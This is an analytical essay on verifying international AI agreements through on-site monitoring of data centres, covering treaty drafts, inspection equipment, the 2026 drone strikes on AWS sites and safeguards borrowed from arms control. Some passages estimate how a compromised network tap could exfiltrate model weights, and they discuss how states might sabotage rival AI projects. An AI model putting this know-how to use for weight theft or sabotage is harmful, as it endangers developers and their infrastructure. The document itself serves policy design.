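No country is known to let a rival monitor its AI data centres, but researchers have drafted detailed plans for it, and several borrow from the IAEA. A host that accepted such a plan would share Iran's worry about what its enemies might learn. Someone planning to bomb a large data centre could already learn most of what they need from outside. The more serious risk is that someone copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They would then have the model, and the owner may never notice.

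### The proposals for on-site monitoring

The most far-reaching plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead the halt, and every member would declare any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A register, updated at least every 90 days, would list the chips' location, type, number and connections. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic would continuously check that nobody used the chips for forbidden training, the computation that produces a model.

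The draft cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for monitoring entrances. The treaty let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving a former missile factory, and sometimes X-ray them, without going inside. Guards at a data centre's gate could similarly catch chips being moved out. But they could not tell what the remaining chips were computing, so Scher and colleagues also want monitoring inside.

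In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence services and interviews with staff, and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress.

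These plans build on earlier work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looked for lessons in nuclear inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argued that governments could begin at once with simple methods if the host agreed. Inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none were removed.

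| Measure | What it would check | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | Whether the register is accurate | Ready |
| Cameras over racks and doors | Whether chips leave or arrive | Ready; the IAEA uses similar cameras |
| Watch on entrances | Whether vehicles carry chips out | Ready; used at missile factories |
| Power and heat sensors | How hard the chips are working | Meters exist, but no reliable way to interpret the readings |
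| Network taps | What the chips send each other | Unproven, especially the analysis of the data |
| Chips that report their own use | Which computations they ran | Basic security features exist; versions that could resist a state may take two to five years |

### What outsiders can already see

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they occupy big buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues explain in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that commercial satellites can pick out cooling equipment, and that infrared images show the heat the chips give off. Data centres also "have an address", as Kahn (2026) put it in Fortune, and their owners need building permits and grid connections and often announce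 their projects.

An outsider can estimate the number of chips too. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site that draws 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. The estimate might be wrong by a third or more, because chips differ and sites have spare capacity. An official register would correct that error, which would help a rival compare national computing power but would hardly help someone plan a missile strike.

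Suppliers' records can narrow the estimate further. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, so the American government could learn from its sales records roughly how many a foreign customer had bought, apart from smuggled ones. It would have no such records for chips that China makes itself. China cannot simply ask Nvidia what it has sold to American companies. Each side would therefore learn most from monitoring when the other relies on domestic suppliers.

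Small sites are harder to find. Sixteen H100s would use about 22 kilowatts, too little for any satellite to detect. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could find a site with 1,000 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A register with a threshold of 16 chips would therefore reveal sites that a rival did not know about, possibly including military and intelligence sites. The draft allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, but still requires the host to declare them.

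| Information | What outsiders can often learn already | What monitoring could add |
|---|---|---|
| Building layout | The buildings, gates and power lines | Which hall holds the most important machines |
| Power and cooling weak points | Substations, generators and outdoor cooling units | Control systems, backup connections and hourly load |
| Staff identities | Names on research papers and social media | Current duties, shifts and access rights |
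| Chip numbers | An estimate from power use and sales | An exact count by type |
| Model weights | Nothing, unless the owner publishes them | In the worst case, a complete copy |

### The equipment and the recordings

A camera over a row of servers carries roughly the same risk as one over centrifuges. If badly aimed, it might capture a password on a screen or a diagram on a whiteboard, though nobody could extract a model from a photograph of the computer that runs it.

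Network taps are far more dangerous because they intercept the data that chips exchange. In some common training methods, that data includes the model's weights. Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each. A hidden radio transmitting a million bits per second would need about 93 days to send a copy, and the host would have a good chance of detecting it. A compromised tap with access to a line carrying ten billion bits per second could send it in less than 15 minutes. The weights would also fit on a portable drive. IAEA inspectors ordinarily carried full storage media away from nuclear plants, but the same routine at a data centre would give a thief ideal cover.

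The draft treaty forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training site, but the host would have to give the monitoring body copies of some models on request, including the finished versions. These models would be weaker than the best existing ones, because they would come from medium-sized training runs and the treaty would ban larger ones. The best models could still be running elsewhere in a monitored data centre, and their owners would not want any taps near them.

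Power sensors reveal less. Scher and Thiergart think power use alone would probably not show what a chip was computing, but it does show when a site is busy. A saboteur could use that to time a power cut for the most damaging moment of a training run, though the developer would probably lose only the work done since it last saved a copy of the model.

The draft allows for chips that the treaty's governing council could switch off remotely if it could not verify compliance. An attacker who gained control of this mechanism could disable a data centre without a missile strike or an agent on site. Nothing the IAEA installed in Iran is known to have had such a function. Baker and colleagues urge caution about monitoring tools that can also be used for enforcement.

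### Inspectors and the people they meet

Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every medium-sized training run on site and in writing. The two countries would also place auditors inside some organisations and interview researchers, whose own government could watch. Members could use their intelligence services for verification. The host would know that some inspectors worked for a rival government, much as UNSCOM's borrowed staff did in Iraq. This is more honest than hiding a spy among international officials, but it would not stop the inspectors from reporting back to that government.

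Many researchers' names are already public. According to Scher and colleagues, OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-5 model lists 470 contributors, and a paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 names 199 authors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. An interview programme would help a rival identify those few hundred, and might show which of them were unhappy or open to bribery. The rival seems more likely to recruit such people than to kill them, since they could supply model weights or explain how to damage a training run.

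The killings in Iran still give a host reason to protect its staff. The people who run a data centre's cooling or security systems are less well known than its researchers, so a list of their names and duties could be more useful to a saboteur than a list of the researchers.

### The reports and the use of findings

The draft AI treaty reverses the IAEA's confidentiality rule. The monitoring body would have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues are probably right to think that both governments would insist on reaching their own conclusions. But each government would then get the other's chip registers and inspection results without any leak.

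Some of this information would be immediately useful to an attacker. Members would have to announce chip transfers at least 14 days ahead, and the monitoring body would discuss the route with the countries involved. A convoy is easier to seize or bomb than a guarded building. The draft lists the seizure of chips among the "Protective Actions" that members could take against forbidden AI development.

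Those actions also include cyber sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware. A member could use them as a last resort if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, the governing council would review them, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet attack, the June 2025 bombing of Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 air strikes on Iraq as precedents.

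Iran complains about the use of an inspectorate's findings to justify an attack, and the draft would make such use official. Scher and colleagues argue that explicit rules would deter violations and make abuse less likely. They may be right about deterrence, but a host would have to assume that an inspection report could help justify bombing it. The draft also asks countries to gather their chips in fewer places, partly because "consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A host that fears an attack would therefore have a reason to spread its chips out.

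### How a data centre differs from a nuclear site

Nuclear inspectors track uranium, and a stolen cylinder of it will be missing at the next count. Inspectors can count and seal chips in much the same way. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original untouched, and the host cannot get the secret back. A single theft of this kind could harm an AI developer more than years of leaked centrifuge figures harmed Iran.

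Secrecy about location matters less for AI data centres than for enrichment plants. Iran kept some of its enrichment plants secret or put them underground, so inspectors could learn things there that satellites might miss. Inspectors at a huge data centre in open country would mostly confirm what a rival had already photographed by satellite.

This difference could shrink. Wasil and colleagues point out that an owner could build a data centre underground and release its heat into a large body of water. If developers also learned to train one model across many small sites, each site would be harder to find. Inspectors' knowledge of locations would then be much more sensitive.

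Baker noted in 2023 that countries have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But each superpower could retaliate with nuclear weapons if the other misused the information, and an inspector could not copy a missile just by having access to the site.

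### Plans to sabotage rivals' AI projects

Several strategists expect governments to attack rival AI projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an idea Hendrycks proposed earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival turn superintelligence into a permanent advantage. Because each side could do this to the other, both might hold back. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the research institute IAPS, describes the possible attacks as hacking data centres or striking them and their energy supply.

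Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls it not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says each project's security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. It adds that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missiles would remain, with a risk of nuclear war.

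These objections only partly reassure a host. A frightened government might try sabotage even if it fails as a deterrent. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges without an open war. Inside information also helps most with this kind of covert sabotage, because the attacker has to know which software controls the cooling or who can enter a server room, while a missile crew needs little more than coordinates.

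AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals would struggle to see how far each other's projects had progressed. Monitors could provide that information, which might prevent an attack based on a false alarm. But it could also show a rival when a real project was close enough to success to be worth attacking.

None of these papers shows that a government has adopted such a plan. They are useful mainly as evidence that influential people in AI now discuss data centres as targets, and a cautious host will have read the papers.

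### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran provided the first clear evidence that a state would attack commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began the second war, its drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another had landed near a site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

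Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) said at the time that it could not be certain whether Iran had aimed at the data centres. The Revolutionary Guards then claimed to have targeted the Bahrain site because it handled computing for the American military, a claim on which AWS declined to comment. But AWS said that only a nearby strike had damaged that site. The drone may have missed, or Iran may have claimed accidental damage as deliberate. The hits in the Emirates are better evidence of intent, because drones are unlikely to strike two separate Amazon buildings by chance.

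Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months after the strikes. Fires had broken out, the authorities had cut the power, and the water used on the fires had done more damage. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently. In July, the Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The claim is probably exaggerated, since Amazon was still talking about repairs in Bahrain in September.

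Iran hit these sites even though no international agency was monitoring them, which weakens its argument about Karaj and suggests that removing monitors would do little to protect a data centre from drones.

Iran's attacks are less informative about peacetime because they took place during a war. The sites also provided general cloud services rather than training for the most advanced AI, and the United States and China would risk far more by bombing each other. But AI data centres are usually larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. Officials in the Emirates have suggested building data centres underground or installing defences against drones.

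### Why fear of attack changes the judgement

A host will judge a camera mainly by its cost and the secrets it might reveal, but a host that expects an attack must also consider how the pictures could help the attacker. Hindustan Times gives an estimate of at least $50 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. If leaked pictures would let an attacker do an extra $500 million of damage, the camera adds $500,000 to the host's expected losses when the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, and $100 million when it is one in five.

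But monitoring might also make an attack less likely. If it reassured the rival enough to cut the chance of an attack from 20% to 15%, and an attack would destroy the whole site, the host's expected loss would fall by $2.5 billion. The pictures would add only $75 million to the expected loss. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, a host that fears an attack should welcome the camera, as long as it believes a clean report would make the rival less likely to attack.

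Iran has little reason to believe that monitoring protects a site, because Israel and the United States bombed sites that inspectors had been visiting. A government that draws the same lesson will see the risks of cameras and expect no protection in return. It will also be quicker to suspect a plot behind an inspector's request, as Abbasi did at Fordow.

The risk of attack also depends on the agreement's purpose. If the rules forbid dangerous training and the host obeys them, accurate monitoring shows its rival that there is nothing to attack. If the two countries are still racing and use monitoring only to watch each other, an accurate report may show that the host is about to win, which could prompt the attack the host feared.

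## Rules that could make monitoring equipment acceptable to a rival

A host that fears an attack will want to check a monitor's equipment and staff for itself. The monitor will want to know that the host has not used those checks to cheat. The disputes in Iran and Iraq suggest six rules that could help both sides, although each has a drawback for the monitor and gives a dishonest host a new way to obstruct monitoring.

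| Rule | Suspicion it removes | Cost to the monitor | How a host could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host examines equipment before installation | The model contains a hidden transmitter | The host learns how the device works and could tamper with it | Object to every device |
| Chance decides which of several identical units go into use | The monitor showed a clean sample and installed a doctored unit | Twice as many units, all under guard | Claim that a seal is broken and demand a new draw |
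| Recordings stay on site under joint seals | Pictures reach a foreign service | Late review and a risk of loss | Withhold the recordings as a bargaining chip |
| No staff on loan from rival governments | Inspectors report to their own capitals | Higher salaries and fewer experts | Reject every capable inspector as a suspected agent |
| Public reports omit locations and names | Reports help an attacker choose targets | Outsiders cannot check the findings | Claim secrecy for an undeclared site |
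| An investigation with deadlines follows an attack | The monitor is hiding its own part in it | The host sees the monitor's devices and logs | Make accusations in order to study the equipment |

### Examination before installation

Iran first examined a sample of the agency's cameras in December 2021, 179 days after the attack on the Karaj workshop. If its experts had taken one apart before any were installed, Iran could still have suspected a particular camera in October 2021, but it would have had trouble casting doubt on the whole model.

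Under START, the 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could bring radiation detectors to the other side's sites. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the host could examine the equipment before it was used. The inspecting country handed over one of each item for the host to buy or examine, and the host had 30 days to say whether it would allow them. The host could then spend up to five days checking each set that arrived later. It could partly dismantle the set in front of the inspectors, who could then test whether it still worked.

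START also let a rival watch some sites permanently. The US State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* lists television cameras among the devices inspectors could install at the gate. If the host's escort decided a device could do something unconnected with monitoring, he could impound it, even after installation. But he had to give his reasons, and if the inspectors disagreed, both sides recorded their views in a joint document, according to the department's *Procedures for Delivering and Examining Equipment and Supplies Transported by Inspection Airplanes*.

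Iran's claim that inspectors hid microchips in their shoes is a good test of this rule. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* to New START, the 2010 successor to START, let the host examine inspectors' personal electronics at every arrival and impound anything suspicious. With that procedure and START's joint document, Iran would have had a dated record of every chip it found, and the lack of such a record would have counted heavily against the claim.

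If Iraqi technicians really took UNSCOM's relay stations apart and still missed the eavesdropping equipment inside, then examining a device can fail to reveal what is hidden in it. Examiners need to know what the device should contain, so the monitor must also hand over its circuit diagrams and parts lists.

The START rule also let a hostile host block additional detectors by not answering a request. The host had to answer within 30 days, but inspectors could not bring in more detectors until it agreed. An AI agreement could treat silence as consent once the deadline passes and require written reasons for a refusal.

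### Random choice among identical units

Whoever handles a device last could have altered it, so the monitor may distrust equipment that the host has examined. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, sum up the problem as "Who gets it last?" They propose making several identical copies of the device. The host checks them all. The monitor then picks one at random for the inspection and another to examine at home, and both sides seal the rest as spares.

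The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 on a similar method for handling the equipment used to measure each other's underground nuclear tests. The monitoring country could deliver two identical sets of instruments in sealed containers. The host chose one set for the test and added its own seals. It could then keep the other for up to 30 days without the monitoring country's staff present.

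The sample camera that the IAEA supplied to Iran would have been more convincing if it had been chosen at random. Suppose an inspectorate brings eight cameras to a data centre that needs four, and the host picks four at random to dismantle. If a spy has doctored one of the eight, the host has a 50% chance of picking it. With two doctored cameras, the chance of picking at least one is about 79%, and with five the host is certain to pick one. A spy who doctored one camera at each of ten such sites would have about one chance in 1,000 of escaping every check. These figures assume that the examiners recognise a doctored camera when they open it.

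MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection works only if nobody alters either unit after the draw. Tamper-indicating housings can help reveal such changes. In *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, Smartt and Gastelum (2015) describe a safeguards camera whose housing has a metal surface that shows drilling and optical fibres in its walls that stop carrying light if cut. They add that ordinary industrial wear can also scratch such surfaces, so a damaged housing may start a dispute.

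Maintenance is the bigger gap, as the relay stations in Iraq showed, so spare parts, tools and software updates would have to go through the same random selection as the original cameras.

### Joint development and the devices proposed for AI

Two countries can also design a device together, so that neither depends on the other's description of it. Britain and Norway began doing this in 2007 (UK government, 2010). They built an "information barrier", which measures a secret object but shows inspectors only an agreed result. In a related exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played the inspectors. But the two are allies, and rivals would find such cooperation slower and more awkward.

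MacArthur, Hauck and Thron say that a jointly designed system should contain no secret keys. The IAEA's cameras break this rule, since each signs its pictures with a private key. The IAEA cannot give the host that key, because the host could then forge pictures, but it could share the separate key that decrypts them. The host would then know exactly what the camera had recorded on its premises. The IAEA would lose little, because the host can already see where the camera points.

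For AI data centres, Baker and colleagues propose network taps and sensors that both sides have vetted, and small "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides guard. The clusters would analyse the data without showing it to the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

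Examining these devices and picking them at random will work less well than it does for cameras. A technician can open a camera and look for an extra part, but a processor has billions of transistors, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design as an unsolved problem. China would also have reason to distrust a monitoring chip that an American company had designed, even if Chinese officials picked it at random, because every copy could have the same flaw.

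Scher and Thiergart also suggest a cruder method that needs no access to the host's code. Each group of chips would have fast internal connections but only a very slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to join a large training run. It would also hinder anyone trying to send model weights out, so this may be one of the few monitoring measures that make a host's secrets safer.

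Rivals could begin with cameras and gate checks at less sensitive sites. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

### Staff and published reports

UNMOVIC stopped borrowing inspectors from governments after the UNSCOM scandal, but a ban on borrowed staff should also cover contractors and technicians. This would be expensive in an AI agreement, because many of the people who understand the newest chips work for American or Chinese companies. The inspectorate could hire them on long contracts and bar them from government security work for some years afterwards, which would reduce the risk of divided loyalty that UNSCOM ran.

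A host's right to reject inspectors needs limits too. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, and Grossi said it had removed about a third of the agency's core group for Iran. Under New START, a host that had accepted an inspector could demand his recall only if he faced criminal charges or had been convicted in the host country, had been expelled from it, or had broken the inspection rules. A similar list would let a host remove a proven spy without letting it dismiss the most capable inspectors.

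The rule on published reports would have kept Fakhrizadeh's place in the alleged weapons organisation out of the public version of the November 2011 report. It would not have protected the four murdered scientists whom the UN had never named, or addressed Abbasi's stronger complaint that saboteurs could use the agency's centrifuge and uranium figures to measure their success.

Inspectors could apply the principle of an information barrier by publishing only whether a number was within the agreed limit, so that an attacker would not learn how many machines had stopped. But other governments would also learn much less when something went wrong. If inspectors had reported only that Iran had exceeded a limit, those governments would not have learned that about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium was out of inspectors' view. The inspectorate would need to give its members exact figures in such a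 case, and some of those members might be planning an attack. The protection should also cover only sites that the host has declared, or it would reward concealment.

### Who should hold the recordings

A host that holds the only copy of the recordings can lose or withhold it, as Iran did with more than 15 months of pictures. If the monitor takes the recordings home instead, the host has to trust people it cannot watch.

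Releasing the pictures on a fixed schedule would limit the damage. If the host handed over recordings every week, but only those at least 30 days old, it would never hold more than 37 days of unreleased pictures. The delay would deprive an attacker of recent information about shifts and deliveries, but it would not hide the layout of a room, which may stay the same for years. It would also delay warnings to the monitor. If the host moved chips out of a data centre, they could run elsewhere for five weeks before the monitor saw the pictures.

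The schedule must not depend on sanctions, votes or anything else outside the monitoring agreement. A host could still break it, but everyone would know the day it did. The February 2021 arrangement had no such day because the two sides kept extending it.

A third country could hold encrypted copies of the recordings. The decryption key could be split into three parts, held by the host, the monitor and the third country, and any two parts would open a recording. The host and the monitor would normally open the recordings together on the agreed date. If the host refused, the monitor and the third country could open them. If the host suspected that the camera had recorded secrets, it could check with the third country's help. A foreign intelligence service would need a copy and two parts of the key to view the recordings secretly.

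Finding such a country would be hard because both rivals would press it for favours and try to spy on it. A neutral location also doesn't guarantee independence. For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to Iran and other countries. The third country could store the copies in its embassy in the host's capital, where they would stay inside the host's borders but legally out of reach of the host's police.

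In 2021, Iran would probably have refused to let a country it trusts hold encrypted copies, because it would have lost its bargaining chip. How it refused would have helped show whether it feared leaks or wanted leverage, since a government that fears leaks might explain what would make the copies safe enough, or even accept them, while one that wants leverage cannot accept any copy outside its control.

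Data from network taps needs a different rule. No sensible host would let a recording that might contain its model weights leave the building, even encrypted, because a thief could steal the file now and the key years later. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such data encrypted on the host's territory, perhaps for only a few days if inspectors find nothing wrong. They also suggest storing only a sample. The host would first send the monitor a short code computed from each file, which would expose any later change to the file without revealing its contents. The monitor would then use the codes to choose which files to keep, so the host could not pick only harmless ones.

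The same kind of code would be useful for cameras. If the monitor received each camera's daily code, the host could not later replace a recording without detection. A typical code is 32 bytes long, so a spy using one code a day to smuggle out a one-trillion-byte model would need more than 80 million years. A code could still carry a brief signal, such as whether a hall was empty, so the host should send the codes itself, a day late.

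### A hypothetical attack on a monitored data centre

In this invented example, drones hit a data centre where an international inspectorate has four cameras. The strike destroys one camera, its storage medium is missing, and the host blames the inspectorate. The column showing what happens without rules loosely follows events at Karaj.

| Day | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The host clears the hall, takes down all four cameras and admits nobody | The host makes the hall safe and photographs the remains of the camera where they lie |
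| 4 to 10 | The inspectorate asks for access and gets no answer | Both sides seal the remains; a new camera comes from the jointly sealed spares |
| 11 to 14 | Officials suggest on television that the cameras guided the drones | The host states in writing how it thinks the monitoring helped, or that it does not know yet |
| 15 to 30 | The inspectorate denies everything and cites its own checks | Experts from both sides open a surviving camera and two random spares; the inspectorate shows who handled the cameras and opened their pictures |
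| 31 to 60 | The two sides argue about legal immunity | A joint report lists the agreed findings and the disputed ones |
| 61 to 90 | Inspectors see the remains for the first time | Arbitrators decide the disputed points while monitoring continues |

At Karaj, the missing storage card may have held up to four months of pictures that existed nowhere else. If copies had been sent to a third country every week, it would have held at most seven days of such pictures. Iran would then have gained little by hiding the card, so its loss would have been less suspicious.

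Deadlines like these are ordinary in arms control. START allowed a delay of at most 12 hours if the host had to examine a replacement detector at the last minute. Rules for handling accusations against inspectors are usually vaguer. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for consultations when a host thinks inspectors have abused their immunity, but sets no deadline for completing them. For unclear findings about AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor first ask for clarification and then investigate the suspicious site more closely. A host that suspects the monitor could follow the same two steps.

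A sincere host would want the remains of the camera preserved, since they might prove its case. It would probably switch off the same model at its other sites and ask for seals or extra visits in the meantime, and the rules should allow this. Iran did neither after the Karaj attack. In the hypothetical case, the clearest signs of a pretext would be refusing every substitute for the cameras and making a demand unrelated to them, such as an end to export controls.

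Some of these signs could mislead. A frightened government may bar foreigners for several days because of unexploded bombs, and its security services may ignore its diplomats' promises. A dishonest government could also follow the whole procedure, but it would then have to keep admitting inspectors and replacing cameras for 90 days, so the monitor would lose little by believing it.

The procedure also tests the inspectorate. If it has nothing to hide, it can open its cameras and produce its access records by day 30. Because there is a deadline, a refusal like Grossi's over the Karaj cameras' immunity would count against the inspectorate.

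### A host that wants to leave

Detailed rules on inspection equipment did not keep Russia in New START, though it had decades of experience with them. Russia blocked inspections in August 2022, and Vladimir Putin suspended its participation the following February. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024), he blamed American provocations. Better cameras would not have changed his decision, or Iran's decision in June 2022 to have the cameras it had accepted voluntarily removed after the IAEA Board censured it.

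Good rules can still make such an exit harder to disguise. A host that has already examined the equipment, chosen the units and helped hold the recordings can make fewer technical complaints. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so the monitor would not have to prove what the host was hiding. Such a clause needs an exception for sites under attack, or inspectors could accuse a host of cheating when it kept them away for their safety.

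### A ban on attacking monitored sites

Equipment rules also don't stop a government from using accurate findings to justify force. RUSI suggests stronger legal protection for safeguarded sites, which would address this problem directly and give the host country something in return for openness.

India and Pakistan have a ban of this kind. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. Although they are bitter rivals, both gain from restraint because each has installations the other could hit. The United States and China would be in a similar position with their data centres. Iran and Israel are not in that position, because Israel does not accept inspections of its whole nuclear programme and had little to gain from promising not to attack Iran's.

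The UN Charter already forbids most attacks on another country's territory. A specific ban on attacking monitored sites would mainly remove the argument that a site was dangerous enough to justify a strike in self-defence. The best objection is that a host could abuse this protection by moving a forbidden project into a monitored building, or filling the building with military computing, and then blocking the inspectors. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues instead allows attacks as a last resort.

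A compromise would end the protection if the host broke the agreement, but then a finding by the inspectorate would make an attack lawful. If this rule had applied to Iran, its protection would have ended with the Board's vote in June 2025, just before Israel attacked. The protection should therefore last for a fixed period after a finding, perhaps 60 days, and end only after a separate vote. The delay would give the host time to let inspectors back in, but also time to hide things.

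A ban on attacks would work better against missiles than against sabotage, since a country can deny that it hacked a cooling system. It would also bind only the governments that signed it, and a permanent member of the Security Council would be hard to punish for breaking it. The ban might mean that an attack would do more political damage to the attacker, but a host country could not rely on it as a defence.

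A duty to condemn attacks would be easier to agree on but would protect even less. The Security Council, with American support, condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor within 12 days in June 1981, but Israel still bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Failing to condemn an attack clearly can nevertheless limit monitoring, because Iran made condemnation a condition for the cameras at Karaj and later for inspections of its bombed sites.

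An inspectorate may not know who attacked a monitored site, and the attacker's allies may sit on its board. A monitoring agreement could therefore require the inspectorate's head to condemn any such attack within a week, without naming the attacker or waiting for a vote. Iran would probably have found this too weak in 2025, since it wanted the United States and Israel named. But if the agreement fixed the wording in advance and made access depend on nothing beyond that statement, a host that still kept inspectors out could no longer blame the inspectorate's silence.
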